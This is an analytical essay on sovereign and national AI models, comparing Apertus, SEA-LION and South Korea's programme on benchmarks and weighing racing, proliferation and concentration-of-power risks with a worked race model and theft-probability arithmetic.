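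The results were different for Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which has only tens of thousands of speakers and several written varieties. The smaller Apertus beat Gemma 4 in all six varieties tested, by 13 to 22 points on a scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. Bilingual judges, who didn't know which model had written what, rated translations into Sursilvan from 0 to 100. They gave Apertus an average of 77, compared with 3.5 for the European model EuroLLM and zero for a model from France's Mistral. The judges came from the developers' circle and didn't rate Gemma. The developers had trained Apertus specifically for Romansh after the main training. This seems to have helped a lot, since the previous version scored only 52 with the same judges.

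AI Singapore's results follow a similar pattern. Extra training helped most in Burmese and Tamil, where Nemotron was very weak, and added little in Indonesian. But Nemotron may have been an easy model to beat. In the Swiss team's English-to-Tamil translation tests, Gemma 4 scored 55 and Apertus 41. AI Singapore might therefore have needed less extra training if it had started from a different foreign model.

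Developers ran both sets of tests on their own models, and AI Singapore also maintains the test it used, which is called SEA-HELM. I would normally be suspicious

 of scores like these, but the Swiss team published several that do its own model no credit. Neither report compares its model with the strongest closed ones on these tasks. An older paper did. Susanto and colleagues, in *SEA-HELM* (2025), found that further training of small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, significantly narrowed the gap to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Much better models have since overtaken both, so that result says little about the gap today. Apertus would presumably lose by more on Swiss facts to the best closed models of late 2026. Whether they have caught up in Romansh is an open question.

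### Fluency, knowledge and values

Tests of national models need to measure fluency, local knowledge and values separately, because a single average can hide a decline in one of them. A model can write flawless Thai but contain little information about Thailand, and a model that contains a lot of information about a country can still refuse to discuss it.

The smaller SEA-LION model scored higher than Nvidia's newer Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on the Thai test overall, 62.6 to 58.7, but lower on the cultural part, 49.0 to 65.6. The Vietnamese results showed the same pattern. A ministry that compared only the overall scores would have picked the model that scored lower on its country's culture.

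In a November 2025 experiment, Gazzetta, a research lab that studies media under censorship, asked chatbots about labour organising in China. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* reports that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had more information on the subject than Gemini or ChatGPT but suppressed it more aggressively. A test that measured knowledge but not values would therefore have ranked DeepSeek above the other two.

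Values also seem easier to change than knowledge. Xu and colleagues trained the smaller Apertus to follow a published charter of principles. Over the last stages of training, its score for agreement with the charter rose from 33 to 67, while its score on questions about Switzerland hardly changed. Whoever controls the end of training can apparently change a model's values a lot without teaching it much about the country.

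### What South Korea meant by "from scratch"

South Korea tried to define what makes a model national. In a programme launched in June 2025, five teams competed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. According to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, the science ministry required a domestic model whose developers had done everything from the design to the main training. A fine-tuned foreign model didn't qualify, however well it performed, so SEA-LION wouldn't count as sovereign under this rule.

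The first dispute was about Naver Cloud, part of Korea's biggest internet company. Its model used a vision encoder, the part that turns images into numbers, with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the ministry allowed open-source tools but required teams to train their own weights from scratch. Ten outside experts had examined the teams' technical reports and training logs. The ministry disqualified Naver Cloud in January 2026, although its model had passed the performance tests. The company accepted the decision.

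Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the rule focused on the wrong thing, because the right and ability to modify and run the model independently matter more than who built its parts. His argument is persuasive on security, since an encoder that Naver had already downloaded, under a licence that allowed changes, would have kept working whatever Alibaba did next. The stricter rule makes more sense if the aim is to prove that Koreans can build every part.

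The second dispute was about scoring. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that the start-up Motif Technologies lost its place in August despite scoring highest on an independent index of model ability, with 47 points against 37 for its nearest Korean rival. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores. Kim (2026) reported in Edaily that the ministry published them with the other teams' consent. Motif had done worse with the expert and user panels. It came last overall, with 65.8 points to the winner's 70.6, and stayed out of the project.

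By then the target was in doubt. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon had said the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". The government decided to continue the competition for models that industry and the public sector could use, and to start the $3.5 billion frontier programme alongside it in March 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubted anyone would use the competition's models if the frontier programme succeeded. Choi Kyoung-jin, another academic, warned against paying twice for the same data sets. Korea may therefore duplicate its own work as well as other countries'.

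### The duplication objection

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, made the general case against such projects on 23 June 2026 in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, an essay that summarises and criticises his argument, says his target was attempts to own the whole stack. He argued that most national champions would be too small, and that most sovereign clouds would cost more and do less than the services they replaced. He predicted "synchronized mediocrity", with countries spending fortunes on inferior copies of last year's technology while the frontier moved on. He wanted countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" by inventing new things within trusted coalitions such as Pax Silica, a US-led initiative he had helped design.

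Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reaches a similar conclusion from trade policy. In *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker*, Omaar argues that when countries put up barriers and duplicate capacity, their separate efforts are each weaker than a joint one would be. Omaar also objects to milder policies, such as Britain's preference for computing on British soil, because a server's location doesn't make it secure. But Omaar blames Washington too, because American tariffs make sovereignty look like self-defence.

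Both arguments suit American suppliers. Helberg's job is to advance American economic interests, and the Milken Institute's *Jacob Helberg* describes him as a former senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, an American software company, and an early investor in several technology firms. Omaar writes for American policymakers and treats foreign limits on American companies as harmful in themselves. These interests don't make the point about duplication wrong, just as Huang's chip sales don't make him wrong. Timing was a bigger problem for Helberg's argument, because he published it while the order against Anthropic's models was still in force. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* points out that he offered partners no assurance that they would keep their access.

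Spending figures support his view of the frontier. India's AI mission has a budget of roughly $1.1 billion over several years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $740 billion in 2026, Fortune reported in October. India's whole budget is about 0.15% of that, and Korea's frontier programme, including private money, is about 1%. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because much of the companies' money pays for cloud services rather than for training models, but after any plausible correction a billion dollars would still be too little for a serious attempt at a frontier model.

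A language model like Singapore's SEA-LION doesn't have to beat the big companies at the frontier. India's budget would cover SEA-LION's estimated computing bill about 20,000 times. Such a model needs good text, people who speak the language and open weights from another developer, and the big companies' spending on frontier models doesn't make any of these more expensive. The duplication objection is therefore weak against a modest project for Burmese, though it is strong against a national rival to ChatGPT.

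### Skills, neglected languages and shared models

Waiting for foreign models to improve, as a critic might suggest, is a gamble for neglected languages. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is newer than Nemotron 3 Nano and the same size, but on AI Singapore's test it scored lower in Tamil, 17 against 22.5, and hardly better in Burmese. Companies improve their models in the languages their customers use, and few customers use languages such as Romansh.

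Defenders also say that people gain skills by building a model. Xu and colleagues give this as one of the purposes of Apertus, and an industry official told Nam that the Korean competition had enlarged the talent pool. This is a reasonable argument for training some models from scratch, because a team that only fine-tunes doesn't learn the rest of the process. But neither source measures the benefit, and a government could also get it by giving universities more computing time.

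Sharing a model is the most direct answer to the objection that national models duplicate work. SEA-LION covers several countries with one project. EuroLLM, which covers the languages of the European Union, translated from English into Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian better than the larger Gemma 4 in the Swiss team's tests. Three small countries probably couldn't have done that as cheaply with three separate models. But countries that share a model have to compromise over which languages come first. AI Singapore's main training mix for SEA-LION, for example, had no dedicated Filipino text, though Filipino was one of the seven languages in the test.

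### Whose culture

The case for a national model depends on the state encoding the culture of its people. Researchers for *Freedom on the Net*, a report by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, warn in Just Security that the state may encode the government's wishes instead. Thailand punishes criticism of the monarchy, and the researchers expect Thai models to reflect such restrictions. They don't report a test of Pathumma, a model released by Thailand's science agency and trained to "understand Thai context and culture". The evidence is firmer for China and Vietnam, where the rules already require chatbots to follow the Communist Party line on sensitive subjects.

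Those rules apply to foreign companies' chatbots as well, so a government can censor a chatbot without owning the model. Owning it makes censorship easier, because the state can change the answers during training and users may never notice that anything is missing. A scientist working on Iran's national AI platform said it was designed to keep working if the country lost its connection to the global internet. That protects Iranians if foreigners cut the connection, but it also means the government would lose less by cutting it themselves.

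Publishing how a model was made offers some protection. The Apertus team has released the model's training data, code and charter, so a Swiss citizen who dislikes its values can find out where they came from and train a different version. If a government keeps its model closed, citizens would have to question the model to find out what it omits, as Gazzetta did with DeepSeek.

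## Racing and proliferation: what models of risk and safety researchers say

People who study catastrophic risks from AI have two worries about sovereign AI. The first is that more national programmes might lead to racing, where developers cut safety work to keep up with each other. The second is proliferation. If more organisations hold powerful models, thieves have more places to steal one from, and more people could misuse one. A programme can add to one risk without adding to the other. For example, a secret military model two years behind the frontier puts no pressure on the leading companies, but it might still be worth stealing.

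No data can settle either question, because no national AI programme has caused a catastrophe and nobody can observe how the last three years would have gone with fewer competitors. The evidence is a small amount of theory and a lot of expert judgement. Researchers can use theory to identify which assumptions a worry depends on and then check whether sovereign programmes meet them, but they can't use it to measure how big the danger is. The experts disagree with each other, and some have projects of their own to promote.

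### How more competitors could make AI less safe

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out a simple mathematical model of an AI race in which n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses only its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

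A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

The answer depends on what the teams know. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ, and its AI would work with a probability of about s − Δ. If it holds back, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is the better choice whenever s is larger than Δ/e, so the leader must keep its safety no higher than Δ/e to stay ahead. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

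If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. In a third case, each team knows only its own capability. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three cases, calculated from the formulas for two sets of values. In the gentler race, enmity is lower and skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| What each team knows | Fierce race (e = 1, μ = 2), 2 teams | Fierce race, 5 teams | Gentler race (e = 0.5, μ = 5), 2 teams | Gentler race, 5 teams |
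|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

These percentages show when extra teams matter, but they aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or e for real companies. More teams raise the risk if every team's capability is public or if no team's is known, unless the race is so gentle that all the teams choose total safety. More teams can lower the risk in a gentle race where each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

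Knowledge of rivals is also dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. The teams are never safer than when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. Whether it is worse to know every team's capability or only one's own depends on the model's parameters. Full knowledge can be safer when enmity and μ are both low.

### Whether sovereign programmes are in the race

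The case with public knowledge most closely resembles the AI industry, because developers publish test scores and anyone can try a rival's released model, though this is less true now that companies restrict some of their best models. In that case, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team, so adding a tenth team that is far behind doesn't affect it.

The model's general warning about the number of teams depends on the assumption that every new team draws its capability from the same range as the leaders, so any newcomer might be a close rival. Switzerland's Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION are plainly not close rivals, and even South Korea's frontier programme has funding equal to only about 1% of what the four biggest American companies planned to spend this year. The racing objection is therefore weak against almost every existing sovereign programme, and would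 become strong only if a country or group of countries got close to the leaders.

This conclusion might not hold, for a few reasons. A leading company might believe a minister's boast about catching up and cut corners on safety. Governments also compete with the leading companies for Nvidia's chips, which could, if anything, slow those companies down. And sovereign AI might increase enmity without adding a serious competitor.

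Frazier (2025) argues something close to this last possibility in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, which addresses sovereign AI directly. He distinguishes "strong" sovereignty, where every part of the AI stack is domestic, from "weak" sovereignty, where trusted allies control some of it. He thinks pursuing the strong kind puts military control before human welfare. Governments would use national security to justify steering AI development through approved institutions with security clearances, and the huge cost would favour large organisations with ties to the armed forces. Weapons and intelligence work would then take money and talent from health care, climate science and open-source projects. As more countries pursued strong sovereignty defensively, they would cooperate less and create the hostile world they had feared.

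Frazier's forecast that countries would grow less content with weak sovereignty looks right after the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. His forecast about military priorities fits the programmes in Switzerland, Singapore and South Korea much less well, because they are mostly about languages, public services and industry, and the Swiss programme has published its training data. Most countries still buy American chips, so they have hardly begun to pursue the kind of sovereignty Frazier argues against. His argument applies best to the United States and China, which have the money and the military motive.

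Frazier's remedies are compatible with some sovereignty. He wants governments to put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, such as 5%, into independent funds for civilian AI. He also proposes agreements under which countries share technology by default and must justify withholding it.

Most other recent writing on racing doesn't address sovereign AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an arms race could end with humanity losing control of AI altogether. This is a reason for the leading states to slow down, but it has little bearing on a country trying to build a chatbot that speaks a minority language such as Romansh.

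### How the risk of theft adds up

A newcomer can add to proliferation risk even if it is far behind the leading developers, as long as it holds a dangerous model. Suppose n organisations each hold the weights of such a model, and each has an independent chance p of losing them in a given year. The chance of at least one loss that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, this is about 10% for five holders and 40% for 25. Over five years, it rises to about 40% for five holders and 92% for 25.

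The 2% is only an illustration. The formula also makes two doubtful assumptions, that every holder is equally careful and that losses are independent of each other. A new national laboratory may well guard its weights worse than a rich company does. If 20 of the 25 holders had a 5% chance of a loss instead of 2%, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be 68%. Holders who all use the same security software might also lose their weights together. The chance of at least one loss would then be lower than the formula gives, but a bad year would involve many more losses.

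The most important assumption is that the weights are both dangerous and not already public. Apertus's developers publish its weights, so nobody needs to steal them. A ministry that rents a model from an American company never holds the weights. So very few of today's sovereign programmes count towards n. A national model near the frontier would count if its owners kept the weights secret, and so would a foreign data centre where an American company had installed its best model.

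*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if AI systems with the skills of expert hackers and virologists spread widely, terrorists and other rogue actors could cause a catastrophe more easily. They want governments to keep advanced chips out of these actors' hands, and they want developers to protect model weights from theft. They treat publishing the weights of a model with expert-level virology skills as a red line.

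Their advice is about rogue actors, but it is also relevant to sovereign AI. Chips are harder to track when they are spread across national data centres in dozens of countries. To follow the advice, a government that publishes its national model, as Switzerland does, would have to stop publishing new versions once they reached some level of capability.

The same three also propose deterrence among the great powers, in which states would sabotage any rival project heading for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if data centres became hard to sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike on them, which would risk nuclear war. Any middle power that came close to superintelligence would presumably become a target too.

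In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Tom Reed asked the Carnegie analyst Anton Leicht why allied countries shouldn't build an open-weight model that stays a few months behind the best American ones. Leicht replied that this would put the Americans "on a clock", because any dangerous ability they developed would be available to every terrorist and rogue state four months later.

This is a good argument against such a model only if the model would be better than existing open-weight ones. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If Chinese developers already publish models six months behind, an allied model four months behind would bring the danger forward by two months.

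### The danger of leaving AI to two countries

Keeping powerful AI in few hands has dangers too. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning who now works mainly on AI safety, names three kinds of catastrophic risk in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025): destructive chaos caused by weak actors, the concentration of power among strong ones, and the loss of control to rogue AIs. Measures against the first risk can easily worsen the second. If only American and Chinese organisations hold the best models, there are fewer places to steal one from, but two governments have a great deal of power over everybody else.

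Aventine's *The Fight to Keep AI from Becoming a Two-Nation Technology* (2026) reports that the European Union's share of the world's AI compute has more than halved since the start of 2023, when it was 12%. Bengio told Aventine that other countries must make sure power over AI "is not concentrated in a few hands" and should at least try developing AI jointly, to practise governing such systems together.

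Other safety researchers share the worry about concentration but don't want middle powers (countries with some influence, but far less than the United States or China) to build frontier models. *How can the middle powers avoid getting...*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists arguments on both sides. If middle powers were stronger, a political failure in Washington wouldn't be a failure for the whole world, and they could press the superpowers to pause reckless development. But their strength could also make war more likely, intensify racing, and make technologies such as bioweapons harder to control. Forethought advises middle powers to secure access to American models and build up leverage. At a late stage, this could include the ability to destroy American data centres if Washington went back on a deal, though that would surely increase hostility.

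*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a proposal linked to the London AI company Conjecture, assumes that middle powers can't seriously compete. By default, they would ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it has won, which the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager". It recommends that they instead form a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, using trade restrictions and sanctions that escalate as a country crosses agreed lines. The agreement would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The proposal aims to protect sovereignty but has little to do with sovereign AI, because countries would be preventing a technology rather than owning it.

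The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio led and more than 100 experts wrote, doesn't settle the dispute. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that it makes no specific policy recommendations. But people who discussed the report in Ottawa wanted middle powers to shape the rules for AI together, and some thought Canada could lead them, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

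A more modest defence of sovereign AI is that a country needs its own experts and some computers to test models and bargain over safety. In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) argue for a small shared pool of compute, enough to keep evaluating models and running critical services if a supplier withdrew. They claim only that this would make dependence reversible, not that it would end it. I find this the most convincing safety argument for sovereign AI, but it requires only testers and computers, not a national model. Britain's AI Security Institute became a leading tester without a British frontier model, but it still lost access in June because testers also need the developer's permission.

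### Trading safety commitments for access

In principle, both sides could benefit if countries that want guaranteed access to frontier models promised to handle them safely and the United States promised not to cut them off. The Carnegie Endowment and Stanford discussed this "assured access" at a workshop on 17 June 2026, within a week of the order against Anthropic's models. The resulting memo, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reports that catastrophic risk rarely features in debates about AI sovereignty. Governments talk about dependence, market concentration and foreign companies extracting value from their data, while large cyberattacks, biological weapons and rogue AI seem remote to them. Even the June order, which Washington justified by the danger of the models, mainly strengthened fears of an American "kill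 switch".

The memo summarizes research and discussion, and doesn't support its claim with a count of speeches or policies. But the claim fits what the leaders said at Évian that week, which was mostly about access. It is also a problem for anyone who defends sovereign AI on safety grounds, since few governments seem to be pursuing it for safety.

The memo gives three doubts about the bargain:

- Many countries don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and without trust its assurances are worth little.
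- The deal looks most workable for countries with something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Others may have nothing to offer, and a country may be able to use its leverage only once before suppliers find an alternative.
- Promises about catastrophic risk mean little to governments whose main worries are development and jobs.

In Leicht's version of the bargain, a country would build a large data centre for an American developer in return for a written promise that its market gets the same models as the American market. If Washington then tried to restrict access, the developer would have a reason to lobby against the restriction. For the most sensitive models, he thinks foreign firms and agencies would also have to meet a shared security standard, including checks on their links to China. Reed mentioned a Wired report that American suspicions about a South Korean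 partner's Chinese links had helped to prompt the June order. If that report is right, the security standard is a safety commitment that Washington would value, and the other country could make it without being worried about rogue AI.

### A shared frontier model

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) offers the most ambitious answer, which is for middle powers to build frontier models together, sharing computers, researchers and data. Bengio is one of the 29 people behind the memo. They accept that national champions duplicate work, whereas a shared model costs the same to train however many countries use it. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, though this count is generous because it includes people who left for America long ago.

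In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that such a project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them. Staff would cost $65 billion, since the project would have to hire researchers away from American companies. Another $80 billion would go on energy subsidies and other payments to keep voters' support, which Leicht calls bribes. He warns that his numbers could be far off. Still, the five European "gigafactories" that Abecassis and colleagues count on would have 100,000 or more chips each, together perhaps a sixth of the chips in Leicht's estimate.

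Getting the chips may be harder than finding the money. The *Blueprint* concedes in a footnote that the chips would be American, and Washington could refuse to sell them. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold the Dutch machines that chipmakers depend on. But Washington could then offer individual members a better deal, and he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. He also told Aventine that he couldn't imagine the members avoiding a fight over who controls the technology. Leicht costed the project but concludes that it won't happen.

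If it did happen, it would be the one sovereign programme to which both safety objections clearly apply, because it would add both a holder of dangerous weights and a serious competitor. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, but this helps only when those teams were already in contention. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a project committed to responsible development would start a "race-to-the-top", in which other developers adopt safer practices to attract researchers. That could happen, but in the race model a less capable team can overtake the leader only by taking fewer precautions, and this project would start from behind. Leicht thinks it might take two years to reach the frontier, and he expects its members to be most tempted to leave during that time.
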